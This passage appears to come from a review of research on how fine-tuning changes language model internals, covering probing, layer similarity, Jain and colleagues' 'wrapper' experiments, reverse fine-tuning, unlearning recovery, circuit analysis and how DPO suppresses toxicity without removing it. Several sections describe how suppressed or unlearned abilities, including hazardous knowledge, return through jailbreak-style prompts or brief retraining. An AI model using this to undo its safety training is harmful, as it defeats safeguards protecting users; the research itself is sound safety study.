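The matrix B comes from pretraining and turns an input x into features. The vector v, known as the head, turns the features into an answer and usually starts from zero or random values. With training inputs xᵢ, correct answers yᵢ and errors rᵢ = v · Bxᵢ − yᵢ, the loss is the sum of the squared errors, and its gradient with respect to B is

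∂L/∂B = 2 Σ rᵢ v xᵢᵀ

Every term ends in a training input. For an input u at right angles to all of them, xᵢᵀu = 0, so

(∂L/∂B) u = 2 Σ rᵢ v (xᵢᵀu) = 0

Training therefore never changes Bu, the features of u. The head v adapts to the altered features of the training inputs, so it no longer fits the unchanged features of u.

Full fine-tuning can give worse answers on unseen inputs than training only the head, as a small example shows. Let the network's answer be v(B₁x₁ + B₂x₂), where v is the head, and let the correct answer always be 2x₁ + 2x₂. B starts as (1, 1) and v starts at 0. The only training example is the input (1, 0), with the answer 2. Training only the head gives v = 2, which is also correct for the unseen input (0, 1). Full fine-tuning with very small steps raises v to about 1.25 and B₁ to about 1.60, which fits the training example because their product is 2. But B₂ is still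 1, so the network answers about 1.25 for (0, 1) instead of 2.

Kumar and colleagues prove more generally that fine-tuning cannot reduce the error below a certain level on test inputs that contain directions missing from the training data, no matter how early training stops. This holds when the pretrained features are good enough and the head is poorly initialized.

Experiments on image classifiers tested the prediction. On new images of the kind used in training, full fine-tuning averaged 85.1% accuracy and training only the head averaged 82.9%. On ten sets of different images, such as photographs for a model fine-tuned on sketches, the order reversed: full fine-tuning averaged 59.3% and training only the head 66.2%. The exceptions were two test sets built to resemble the training data closely. Training the head first and then the whole network did best on both kinds of image, averaging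 85.7% and 68.9%. The theory predicts this result because the features change less when full fine-tuning starts with a good head.

Direct measurements of features match the theory less closely. In a model that classifies animals, fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images by 0.0188 on average and those of unfamiliar images by 0.0167. The features of unfamiliar images moved less, as predicted, but still almost 90% as far. Real images are never at right angles to the whole training set, so the theory implies only that the features of unfamiliar images tend to move less, not that they stay fixed. The theory may also matter less for chat models, which normally keep their pretrained output layer and so start fine-tuning with a good head.

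### Larger decoder models

Most current language models are decoders, which produce text from left to right. In these models too, fine-tuning changes the late layers most, and the change depends on the input. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) compares Google's Gemma-2-9B with its instruction-tuned version. The two had similar activations at every depth on ordinary web text, but their later layers differed on prompts containing instructions. This resembles the result for BERT, although the paper notes that the developers might have trained only Gemma's later layers.

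The changes in larger models can be strikingly small. In *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), Zhao, Gong and colleagues compared base and fine-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and of OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Their main similarity measure was centred kernel alignment (CKA). If K and K′ hold the dot products between all pairs of inputs in the two models, after centring, then

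CKA = tr(KK′) / √(tr(K²) tr(K′²))

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Like the correlation score, CKA is 1 when two layers differ only by a rotation. In the 32-billion-parameter model, it stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56 and fell to about 0.94 at the last layer. Weights followed the same pattern: in the 13-billion-parameter model, the last layer's weights moved about twice as far as those of the early layers.

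*Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that the layers most open to change in fine-tuning are partly predictable, because they are also the layers where CKA shows a sharp shift from one layer to the next.

Recent studies mostly suggest that the top layers are not responsible for the new behaviour that fine-tuning produces. Zhao, Gong and colleagues trained low-rank updates in only one part of the network at a time. In OLMo2-7B, restricting the updates to one inner fifth of the layers gave 37.5% on the GSM8K mathematics problems, compared with 28% for updating every layer. In the 1-billion-parameter model, updating only the top fifth gave 13.5%, compared with 19% for every layer. They also swapped blocks of layers between base and fine-tuned models, but this changed scores on a general knowledge test by only 0.001 to 0.003, too little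 to show where the new behaviour is.

Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) directly compared representational change with causal importance in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned four decoder models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama-2-7B, on sentiment, translation and question answering. To find the important connections, they used gradients to estimate how much the output would worsen if each connection carried activations from a corrupted input. The 400 highest-scoring connections were enough to preserve at least 90% of performance. Actually patching in the corrupted activations confirmed that disrupting these connections did much more damage than disrupting random ones.

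Representations changed most in roughly the last tenth of the layers. The important components clustered in a few layers, often not the ones that changed most, and the size of a layer's change was only weakly correlated with its importance. A large change alone is therefore poor evidence that a layer matters. This is consistent with the earlier result on bad medical advice, in which Ciaperoni and colleagues found both the largest change and a causal effect near the output.

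Li and colleagues also found a parallel to the preposition experiment across 24 pairs of dissimilar tasks. Fine-tuning on one task usually harmed performance on the other, and did more harm when the two relied on the same components. Freezing the shared components during training prevented some of this harm.

Noise in the fine-tuning data also seems to affect some layers more than others. In *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Li and Sen corrupted the fine-tuning data of five models with wrong labels, bad grammar or typing errors. Wrong labels generally did the most damage. The effects of noise were mainly in task-specific layers, while attention patterns stayed fairly stable.

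Probes work best on different layers from those that fine-tuning changes most. According to *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026), probes on Qwen3, Llama3 and Gemma3 models work best at about 50–70% of the network's depth. Researchers who probe only the last layer could conclude that fine-tuning removed information when it only changed how the model prepares its output.

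A high similarity score can also mislead, because a single number for thousands of dimensions can easily hide a small change in a direction that matters. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) reports that activations before and after supervised fine-tuning had very high cosine similarity, but a sparse autoencoder trained on the base model represented them with markedly different features. Some of that difference may arise because the autoencoder was not trained on the fine-tuned model's activations.

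### Information that is present but unused

Merchant and colleagues acknowledge that BERT may not use all the information their probes could detect. Earlier tests had shown that models fine-tuned on MNLI often ignore grammar and rely on shortcuts, such as how many words two sentences share, yet probes could still detect grammatical information in these models.

*The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a systematic review, counts 147 probing studies of syntax, 85% of which recovered the information they tested for. Success rates hardly differed between grammatical phenomena, although the models' behaviour varied from one phenomenon to another. Because probes succeed so often, they can't distinguish well between information a network uses and information it merely contains.

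Control tasks, which compare a probe with one trained on random labels, address only part of this objection. They rule out probes powerful enough to learn almost anything, but a layer can still store a property that no later layer uses.

Reusing a probe trained before fine-tuning is a stricter test than training a new one, because the old probe succeeds only if the information has kept its form, while a new probe can find information that has moved to different directions. In *Quantifying the Contextualization of Word Representations with Semantic Class Probing* (2020), Zhao, Dufter and colleagues trained probes on BERT to recognise 34 classes of meaning, such as whether "Apple" is a company or a food. At layer 11, the probes scored 0.835 out of 1. After BERT was fine-tuned on parts of speech, the same probes scored 0.072, but newly trained ones scored 0.735, so most of the information was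 still there in a different form.

Like a probe trained before fine-tuning, later layers read information from particular directions in an earlier layer's activations. If fine-tuning changes those directions and the later layers don't adapt, they can't use the information, even though a new probe would find it easily. This helps to explain how fine-tuning can seem both drastic and conservative.

Larger models seem to keep the format of their internal representations better during fine-tuning. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Shrivastava and Holtzman, in which probes trained on base models often worked on the instruction-tuned versions. The paper itself reports that probes also transfer to distilled models, which learn from another model's outputs, even though the relevant directions have rotated.

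*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) applies an even stricter version of this test to models trained on an artificial grammar. The researchers fine-tune a model on only some of the grammar's rules, train a probe on the fine-tuned model using sequences that follow those rules, and then test the probe on sequences containing a rule left out of fine-tuning. Since the probe has never seen that rule, it can succeed only if the network still represents the rule in the same way as the ones that were kept. The paper describes forgetting as a fast suppression of behaviour and a slow drift of representations, so a network can stop showing an ability well before the information behind it fades.

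To find out whether the network uses the information, a researcher has to intervene. If a probe reads a property along a direction w of length 1, one can remove that direction from the activations:

h′ = h − (h · w) w

If removing the direction the probe found worsens the output on questions that depend on the property, and removing a random direction does not, the network was probably using the property. If nothing changes, the network may still have a second copy of the property in another direction, so researchers often train a new probe and repeat the removal until no probe can detect the property.

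*Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026) uses a related test, activation patching, on sentences where the reader has to work out who performs an action. In "Mary persuaded John to leave", John leaves, but in "Mary promised John to leave", Mary does. A small Qwen3 base model answered only 37.5% of one type of question correctly, while a probe on its layer 18 reached 91.7%.

In base models, patching had its largest effect at the same layer where the probe worked best. In instruction-tuned models, the largest effect came ten layers later. In the layers between, a probe could read the answer, but the information was not yet in a form that could affect the output. Probing alone would not have shown that instruction tuning had moved the point at which the information takes effect.

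## Experiments on small networks whose abilities are known

Researchers can show that fine-tuning removed an ability only if they know what the network could do before and how it did it. Nobody has a full account of this for a large language model, so Jain and colleagues worked mostly with small networks whose abilities they had chosen. They wrote some abilities directly into a network's weights and taught others with an artificial language whose rules they knew.

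### A definition of capability

Jain and colleagues split each input x into an identifier xᵢ, which specifies an operation, and the data x_d to apply it to. In "count the a's in cabab", the data is "cabab". A capability is a function f from data to answers. A network M has the capability if there is some layer l at which

Readout_l(M(x)) = f(x_d)

for every input x with that identifier. The readout is linear, as in a linear probe. The definition ties a capability to a range of inputs: an 8-bit adder can add, but only numbers that fit into eight bits. Real networks will rarely meet the condition for every single input, and the researchers offer it as an idealisation.

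Fine-tuning can build on a capability f by applying a further function g to its result, so that the network computes g(f(x_d)). The capability is strongly relevant to the new task if some g gives the right answer on every possible input for the task. It is weakly relevant if g works only on the fine-tuning examples. For example, if the task is to continue a film review in the same spirit, recognising sentiment is strongly relevant, while spotting negative words is only weakly relevant because it works for many reviews but fails on "definitely not bad". When the capability was weakly relevant, the researchers could often trace g to a few components in the later half of the network, and they call g a wrapper in those cases.

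### Compiled and trained networks

The first kind of network comes from Tracr, a tool that translates a short program into the weights of a transformer. It has three layers and counts the a's in a string by attending to them. The second kind is a transformer with about 3 million parameters, trained on strings of a's, b's and c's from a formal grammar, which is a set of rules for expanding symbols until only letters remain. Each input to this network starts with tokens that identify a task, such as counting the a's among the last 40 letters.

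The share of pretraining questions about each letter also varied. In one version, 99.9% of the counting questions were about a's and 0.1% about b's. After 200,000 steps, this network counted a's perfectly but got b's right only 27% of the time. In another version, half the questions were about a's and 30% about b's, and the network could count both almost perfectly.

### Counting b's by counting a's

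The researchers then fine-tuned the networks to count only b's. They planted a shortcut in some of the training sets by making the number of b's in every string exactly one more than the number of a's. A network can then get the right answer by counting the a's and adding one. In the notation above, f is the number of a's and g(n) = n + 1. On a string with 3 a's and 7 b's, the same method gives 4 instead of 7, so counting a's is only weakly relevant to counting b's.

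The table gives the percentage accuracy of the grammar-trained networks after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. "Ordinary strings" are strings without the planted shortcut.

| Questions about b's in pretraining | Fine-tuning strings with the shortcut | Counts b's, shortcut strings | Counts b's, ordinary strings | Counts a's, ordinary strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | None | 79.7 | 99.8 | 10.2 |
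| Rare | 80% | 99.7 | 85.7 | 6.6 |
| Rare | All | 100 | 0 | 17.5 |
| Common | None | 95.4 | 100 | 97.5 |
| Common | 80% | 100 | 100 | 87.4 |
| Common | All | 100 | 19.6 | 41.2 |

Where b's had been rare and the shortcut always held, the network scored 100% on shortcut strings and 0% on the rest, so it had not learned to count b's at all. Even a network that could already count b's almost perfectly dropped to 19.6% on ordinary strings after training only on shortcut strings. If a fifth of the training strings broke the pattern, it kept counting properly. Being able to count beforehand therefore usually protected the network from the shortcut, but not when the shortcut worked on every training string.

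Judging by their answers in the last column, the networks in the top three rows had mostly lost the ability to count a's.

### Finding the old count

To test whether an old ability survives fine-tuning, researchers can delete parts of the network and see whether the ability reappears. If L is the loss on the old task, setting a weight w to zero changes L by roughly −w · ∂L/∂w. Jain and colleagues removed the neurons for which w · ∂L/∂w was largest, since removing those should help the old task most. In networks with a wrapper, deleting just 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability to count a's and damaged the ability to count b's. In a compiled network fine-tuned with the shortcut, deleting a single weight raised accuracy on a's by over 60%. The pruned network still gave a range of answers, so it was not scoring well by repeating one common number.

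This is strong evidence for a wrapper. The researchers used the old task to choose which neurons to delete, but deleting a dozen neurons seems unlikely to have created a counting mechanism.

Results from linear probes are consistent with this. In most of the fine-tuned networks, a probe could still read the number of a's, with accuracy rising through the layers much as in the pretrained network. Accuracy fell where b's had been rare and the learning rate was higher, so the probe did not succeed equally well on every network, even though a head that simply averages over the letters makes every letter's count readable.

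A third test imitates a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to do what its safety training suppressed. The researchers pretrained a network with three tokens that all meant "count". Two appeared only in questions about a's, while the third appeared in questions about every letter. The researchers then fine-tuned the network to count b's, using only the third token. After this, the network failed to count a's when the question used that token. It still counted them perfectly when the question used either of the other two, provided that questions about b's had been common in pretraining. Even when the network failed, a probe could read the number of a's from its middle layers.

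### Training on the old task again

Jain and colleagues also introduced reverse fine-tuning, in which they trained the fine-tuned network on its original task again and measured how quickly the lost behaviour returned. For comparison, they took a network that had only learned to count b's and taught it to count a's.

Networks with a strongly relevant capability (those that had often counted b's in pretraining) recovered the ability to count a's in 100 to 1,000 steps. Networks with a weakly relevant capability took about 3,000 steps, only about a third fewer than the 4,500 the comparison network took. However, the comparison network also needed a higher learning rate, while the fine-tuned networks recovered even at a low one.

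Networks given training meant to destroy the ability also recovered it about as fast as the other networks. The researchers had trained them to give the number of b's when asked for the number of a's, which is wrong unless the two numbers match.

Their more realistic test used the story network described earlier, which has 91 million parameters. They tried three ways of removing plot twists. All three filtered stories with twists out of the training data. The second also added the instruction "Twist" to stories without twists, and the third also replaced the instruction "Foreshadowing" with "Twist". They then trained each network on stories that all had twists. The table shows the share of generated stories with a twist, according to a classifier that is right 92% of the time.

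| Network | Start | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered | 44% | 81% | 81% | 82% |
| Filtered, "Twist" added | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Filtered, "Foreshadowing" replaced | 31% | 88% | 50% | 75% |
| Pretrained without twists | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

Jain and colleagues conclude that the "deleted" ability comes back easily. The loss on stories with twists supports this, because it fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level that the network pretrained without twists never reached. The shares in the table are weaker evidence. Filtering alone had left twists in 44% of the stories, so there was less to recover. The fairest comparison is between the second and fourth rows, which start with equal shares. The network pretrained with twists had a much higher share at 30 and 300 steps, but not at 3,000. Nearly all of these shares are multiples of one sixteenth, so each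 was probably measured on only about 16 stories, which would also explain the odd fall from 88% to 50%.

### When the old ability does not survive

Wrappers did not always form. A larger learning rate and training data without a shortcut each made them less likely.

The compiled networks show the effect most clearly, because their attention patterns are easy to read. Without a shortcut, a learning rate of 10⁻³ was too low for the network to learn to count b's, and it reached only 27%. At 10⁻², it learned to attend to b's while still attending to a's, so the new ability developed alongside the old one. At 10⁻¹, training distorted the old attention pattern, and reverse fine-tuning at a low learning rate no longer restored it. With the shortcut always present, the network kept attending to a's even at the highest rate.

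In a second compiled network, the first layer sorts the letters of a string and the last layer reads off the fifth largest. The researchers fine-tuned it to report a letter at a different rank. At the lowest learning rate, 10⁻⁴, the network kept its sorting, changed only which position it read, and reached 91% accuracy. At 10⁻³ and 10⁻², training damaged the sorting, and accuracy was only 28.5% and 52.6%, respectively. At 10⁻¹, accuracy was 99.3%, presumably because training had built a new mechanism.

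The networks trained on the grammar were more robust than the compiled ones. At the highest fine-tuning rate, 10⁻⁴, accuracy at counting a's fell to between 12% and 24% even in networks that had often counted b's in pretraining, but reverse fine-tuning still restored the ability, even at a low learning rate. Compiled weights may be more fragile than learned weights because they are mostly zeros and contain one exact program. The learning rates are also not comparable, because the two experiments used different update rules.

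The shortcut was designed so that a wrapper would be enough, and without the shortcut, a wrapper achieved much less. When b's were rare in pretraining and there was no shortcut, the grammar network fine-tuned at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ counted b's correctly only 52% of the time. It reached 100% only at higher learning rates, where pruning no longer uncovered a wrapper. The claim that fine-tuning adds a thin wrapper over intact abilities is therefore best supported for light training on tasks that an old ability nearly solves.

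*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* suggests what happens under heavier training, since its learning rate for fine-tuning was as high as in pretraining. Behaviour was suppressed quickly, and then the representations drifted slowly. The researchers attribute the drift to random movement of the weights and give a simple argument for its timing.

With the update rule they used, each step moves a weight by about the learning rate η. If the steps keep pointing the same way, the weight moves a distance of about ηt in t steps. If their directions are random, it moves only about η√t. The number of steps needed to cover a distance D is therefore

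t ≈ D/η for steady movement

t ≈ (D/η)² for random movement

A learning rate three times as high should suppress the behaviour three times as fast and erode the representation nine times as fast. The curves for three learning rates fitted both predictions. In another run, the researchers changed the loss so that it stopped lowering the probability of the grammar rules left out of fine-tuning once these had become unlikely. The representations decayed on the same schedule, so continued suppression did not cause the decay. A penalty that held the weights near their pretrained values delayed or prevented the decay.

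They also pretrained a small transformer on English and French and then trained it only on English. It stopped writing French long before step 100. When they reintroduced French soon afterwards, the network recovered it immediately. When they waited until after about step 100, by which time its representations of French had started to decay, it relearned French much more slowly. Similar tests on two Qwen2.5-Coder models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, showed the same two stages only in some cases. The wrapper picture may therefore describe an early stage of fine-tuning, whose length depends on the learning rate.

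### A task the base model could not do

In the counting experiments, the networks already had an ability close to the one they needed. Lin (2024), in *Fine-tuned network relies on generic representation to solve unseen cognitive task*, looked at a task that GPT-2 could hardly have met in pretraining. Neuroscientists use it to study decisions in animals, and Lin turned it into text. Each prompt gives a cue, either "motion" or "colour", along with numbers for the evidence on each side. The numbers come from two hidden quantities between −1 and 1, c_m for motion and c_c for colour:

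left = (1 − c_m)/2, right = (1 + c_m)/2

green = (1 − c_c)/2, red = (1 + c_c)/2

Green counts as left and red as right. If c_m is 0.2 and c_c is −0.5, the motion evidence is 0.4 for left and 0.6 for right, and the colour evidence is 0.75 for green and 0.25 for red. The correct answer is "Choose right" if the cue is motion and "Choose left" if it is colour. The model has to store the cue, select the matching pair of numbers and compare them.

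Lin fine-tuned the pretrained GPT-2, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, and trained a second copy on the task from random weights. The second copy needed ten times as many examples to perform equally well. Lin then switched off one attention head at a time. In the fine-tuned model, the heads whose removal hurt performance were mostly in later layers, and their attention patterns did not look specific to the task. In the model trained from scratch, only heads in the first layer mattered much, and these attended to the numbers in the prompt.

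The two networks evidently solve the same task in different ways, and Lin concludes that the fine-tuned one relies on general-purpose heads from pretraining. That is plausible, but the head experiment doesn't establish it, because switching off a late head may stop the model from writing a valid answer without affecting how it compares the numbers. The outputs of those late heads did distinguish between "left", "right" and invalid answers, which fits this possibility. Lin notes that the study covers a single task and that much of the analysis is qualitative.

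If Lin is right, fine-tuning gave GPT-2 a new ability, not just a wrapper around an old one, and built it largely from parts the model already had.

### What fast relearning shows

Jain and colleagues argue that if a behaviour returns after a few steps of reverse fine-tuning, the original training cannot have changed the capability much. They suggest that earlier theory could make this argument precise. Le Priol and Bengio (2020) developed part of that theory in *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models*, using simple models of cause and effect. They justified using distance in parameter space as a measure of how fast a model will adapt, and also found cases where the model with cause and effect reversed adapts faster than the correct one.

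For a fine-tuned network, this theory supports the more modest conclusion that fast relearning means the weights are close to weights that perform the task. The mechanism could be intact under a wrapper, or it could be gone, with enough related features left to rebuild it quickly.

Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, found signs of such rebuilding. They fine-tuned DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, to recognise names in text, and ranked its neurons by how strongly they responded to place names. They then set the weights of the top half to zero, which certainly destroyed part of the old mechanism. The model's F1 score fell from 0.937 to 0.034, but returned to 0.915 after two passes through the training data. Many of the neurons that took over had previously responded to similar concepts, and the concept reappeared in earlier layers than those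 it was removed from.

However, the recovery was not especially fast, since the original fine-tuning had taken only three passes. The method also worked less well on DistilGPT2, a smaller version of GPT-2. Removing the place-name neurons lowered its score only from 0.434 to 0.385, whereas removing the same number of neurons at random lowered it to about 0.22.

Relearning speed reveals differences between models that their outputs do not. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained one small language model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model's outputs in both languages, until the two models' outputs were almost indistinguishable. When they trained both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster. A third network, trained from random weights to imitate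 the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. The advantage must therefore come from what the bilingual training left in the weights. But that training leaves many things that help with relearning, such as features for common words, and the experiment does not show that the whole ability survived.

Unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge, seems to leave traces of that knowledge in specific features. *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?* (2026) compares image models that have undergone unlearning with models retrained without the unwanted data. Replacing selected features in an unlearned model with their counterparts from a retrained model made the unlearned model relearn more like the retrained one. Replacing random directions did not have this effect.

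In *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, Zhou (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on invented facts, such as "Myrorak's element is zoridium", to separate the memory of a fact from familiarity with its parts. A control version was trained on Myrorak and zoridium equally often, but never together. Both versions then trained on a stream of other facts until the first had partly forgotten the link, and Zhou then taught the link to both. The first version needed about 0.7 fewer updates than the control, a saving equal to roughly 18% of the updates needed to teach a wholly new fact. A version first trained on a wrong element for Myrorak had no advantage over the control, so practice at answering the question was not enough to produce the saving.

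Memory of the fact itself therefore speeds up relearning, but only modestly. The first version had not fully forgotten the fact and still somewhat favoured the right answer before relearning began, but its advantage in relearning remained after Zhou adjusted for this. Zhou's facts also came from a short round of training, and knowledge from pretraining may be more durable.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, found evidence of that durability with a better test. They took models that had been made to unlearn a set of facts, retrained them on some of those facts, and tested them on the others, which could not be guessed from the first group. For knowledge from pretraining, the models recovered 88% of their accuracy before unlearning. The retraining could not have taught those answers, so the information must still have been in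 the weights. Later methods may only slow such recovery, as the one in *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) did for hazardous biology knowledge.

This design rules out new learning, which ordinary reverse fine-tuning cannot do, but it suits separate facts better than a single skill such as counting. For skills, tests without retraining, such as Jain and colleagues' pruning, provide better evidence. Sharma and Trivedi (2026) report a comparable result in *Representational Inertia* for models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. When the later layers of a fine-tuned model receive the base model's activations at a middle layer, they usually still produce fluent text and behave much like the base model. This alone does not show where in the network the fine-tuned behaviour resides.

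## Comparing circuits before and after fine-tuning

Jain and colleagues could test whether a pretrained mechanism survived fine-tuning because they already knew what the mechanism was. In a large language model, researchers have to find the mechanism first. They usually look for the task's circuit in the base model and then check whether the fine-tuned model still uses it.

### Finding and scoring a circuit

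The search treats the model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLP layers. An edge joins two nodes if the output of one can affect the input of the other. All components share the residual stream, so almost any component can affect any later one, and the graph has far more edges than nodes.

Path patching applies activation patching to one connection at a time. While the model processes a normal prompt, the researcher replaces what the connection carries with what it carries on a corrupted prompt, which has a different answer. If p is the probability of the right answer before the replacement and p′ the probability afterwards, the score is

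(p′ − p) / p

A score of −0.5 means that corrupting this one connection halves the probability of the right answer. The researcher works backwards from the output, building the circuit from the connections with the most negative scores.

Testing every edge this way is too slow for large studies, so many use an approximation called edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG):

score = | (e_corr − e_clean) · (1/m) Σ ∇L(e_k) |

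Here e_clean and e_corr are the activations in the normal and corrupted runs, and ∇L(e_k) is the gradient of the loss at one of m points between them. The score multiplies the change in an activation by the loss's sensitivity to that activation. Scoring every edge takes only a few runs.

Faithfulness measures how much of the model's performance the circuit can reproduce alone:

faithfulness = F(circuit) / F(model)

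Faithfulness is F(circuit) / F(model), where F is a measure of performance, such as accuracy. To measure F(circuit), researchers disable everything outside the circuit, often by fixing each outside component's output at its average over many prompts. If the model scores 80% and the circuit alone scores 60%, faithfulness is 0.75. A high score shows that the circuit is sufficient for the task, but the model may also have other ways to do it.

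### Tracking objects in boxes

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) used path patching on Llama-7B, an early open model from Meta. Their prompts list seven boxes and their contents, such as "The apple is in Box F", and end with a question such as "Box F contains the". The correct next word is "apple", and a random guess among the seven objects would be right 14% of the time. The list names each object before its box, but the question names the box first, so the model can't just find a matching phrase and copy the word that follows.

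The circuit they found has 72 attention heads, which fall into four groups:

1. Where the list mentions Box F, "structure reader" heads collect information about that part of the prompt.
2. Where the question mentions Box F, "position detector" heads use this information to work out where the right object is in the list.
3. At the last word of the prompt, "position transmitter" heads copy in that position.
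4. "Value fetcher" heads use the position to find the object and copy it to the output.

The model therefore finds the object mainly by its place in the list. To test this, Prakash and colleagues patched activations between prompts. The first prompt lists a book, a cup and a computer and asks about the computer's box. The second lists a document, a pot and a cross and asks about the document's box. If the position heads carry a place in the list, patching their activations from the first prompt into the second should make the model answer "cross", because the cross and the computer are both third. About 70% of the heads in the two position groups carried this kind of information. The role of the structure readers, named for the words they attend to, is less certain because the tests did not link them to any of the three kinds of information examined.

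The researchers then tested the same 72 heads in three models fine-tuned from Llama-7B. Vicuna was fine-tuned on conversations that users had shared. Goat and FLoat were fine-tuned on the same arithmetic problems, Goat with LoRA and FLoat with full fine-tuning. Both became much better at the box task, even though their fine-tuning data didn't include it.

| Model | Accuracy, whole model | Accuracy, Llama-7B's circuit alone | Faithfulness |
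|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Goat | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| FLoat | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

Random sets of the same number of heads scored almost zero. In Goat and FLoat, the old circuit alone did better than the whole base model, so training on arithmetic had improved the circuit. But that improvement accounts for less than half of the gain (7 of the 16 points in Goat). When Prakash and colleagues searched Goat and FLoat from scratch, they found circuits of 175 heads that included nearly all of the original 72. The extra heads did the same jobs as the old ones, so fine-tuning had added heads to existing steps without adding new steps.

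All MLP layers stayed switched on in these tests, so the faithfulness scores reflect how the models move information between words and provide little evidence about how the MLP layers process it.

### Patching one model into another

To find out which step had improved, Prakash and colleagues used cross-model activation patching. They gave two models the same prompt and replaced the outputs of groups of attention heads in one model with those from the other. If an activation from Goat makes Llama-7B more accurate, that activation carries something that fine-tuning improved. Ciaperoni and colleagues later applied this method to whole layers of the models trained on bad medical advice.

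Patching the value fetchers' outputs from Goat or FLoat into Llama-7B raised its accuracy to that of the fine-tuned model. Patching in the position transmitters' outputs also raised accuracy substantially. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning improved both the information about position and the model's use of it to fetch the object.

The result for the value fetchers is hard to interpret because they come last. Their outputs already reflect any improvement in earlier steps, so patching them would help even if the value fetchers had not changed. The result for the position transmitters is clearer evidence that some of the improvement arose before the last step.

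Llama-7B could use these activations even though it had never trained with them, so fine-tuning must have largely preserved the form in which the heads pass on information. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) similarly attributes biases to post-training that tunes a mechanism already present after pretraining.

### How preference tuning reduces toxicity

Training can also suppress a behaviour while leaving its mechanism in place. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied this in GPT-2 Medium, a small model from OpenAI. They trained it with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common form of preference tuning. For a preferred reply y₊ and a rejected reply y₋, the loss is

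−log σ( β [ log(π(y₊)/π₀(y₊)) − log(π(y₋)/π₀(y₋)) ] )

Here π is the probability the model being trained gives a reply, π₀ is the probability the base model gives it, σ maps its input to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. The loss falls when the model favours the preferred reply over the rejected one more strongly than the base model did.

The researchers looked for toxicity in the MLP layers, whose output is a sum over neurons:

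MLP(x) = Σ g(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

The key vector kᵢ and the nonlinear function g determine which inputs x activate neuron i, which then adds its value vector vᵢ to the residual stream. Lee and colleagues trained a probe that recognised toxic comments with 94% accuracy, and selected the 128 value vectors closest to the probe's direction. Many of these vectors made insults and swear words more likely. Subtracting just one of them near the output reduced the model's average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305, which confirms that the direction affects what the model writes.

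DPO reduced the toxicity score to 0.208 but barely changed the toxic value vectors, whose cosine similarity with the originals stayed above 0.99. Instead, the neurons those vectors belong to activated less. Small changes to many earlier neurons together shifted the residual stream away from the inputs that activate the toxic neurons. Making a few of the toxic neurons easier to activate returned toxicity to its original level.

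This change resembles the wrappers that Jain and colleagues found, but it was spread over many layers, while their wrappers involved a few late components. Lee and colleagues suggest that DPO spreads the change because it discourages the model from moving far from the base model, which ordinary supervised fine-tuning does not do. They did not test this explanation.

A follow-up study co-authored by Andrew Lee found that lower activation of toxic neurons explains only a small part of DPO's reduction in toxicity. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) took the 256 neurons most closely aligned with toxicity in each base model and set each neuron's activation to its average after DPO. This produced 24% of DPO's reduction in GPT-2 Medium, and between 2.5% and 16.5% in three larger models, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B.

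Most of the reduction in toxicity came from slight shifts across all the MLP neurons. Just over half of the neurons moved their output away from the toxic direction and the rest moved theirs towards it, with the net effect of making the text less toxic. When Yang and colleagues patched in only the neurons that had moved away, toxicity fell further than under DPO in two models and nearly as far in the other two. A larger reduction than DPO's could be expected, since this patch leaves out every neuron that moved towards the toxic direction.

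Yang and colleagues agree that the toxic value vectors survive DPO almost unchanged, so there is still evidence that the old ability remains. But the change that suppresses this ability involves too many neurons for a small circuit to describe.

### Arithmetic that the base model does badly

In the box task, the base model was already right two thirds of the time. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) argues that this makes reuse more likely, and studies tasks that the base model does badly. The team fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, separately on five kinds of mathematics problem, including continuing number sequences and finding least common multiples. In the main comparison, the model's accuracy ranged from 16% to 40% before fine-tuning and from 79% to 100% after full fine-tuning.

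One study used EAP-IG to find a circuit containing 5% of the model's edges at several checkpoints during fine-tuning. It measured change as the average number of nodes or edges that entered or left the circuit between consecutive checkpoints, divided by the number in the initial circuit. Edges changed two to three times as much as nodes. Most of the new nodes were in the middle and later layers, and most of the edge changes were in the middle layers, while the early layers stayed much the same. Edges also changed more than nodes under full fine-tuning, under three methods that train few weights, and in two larger models.

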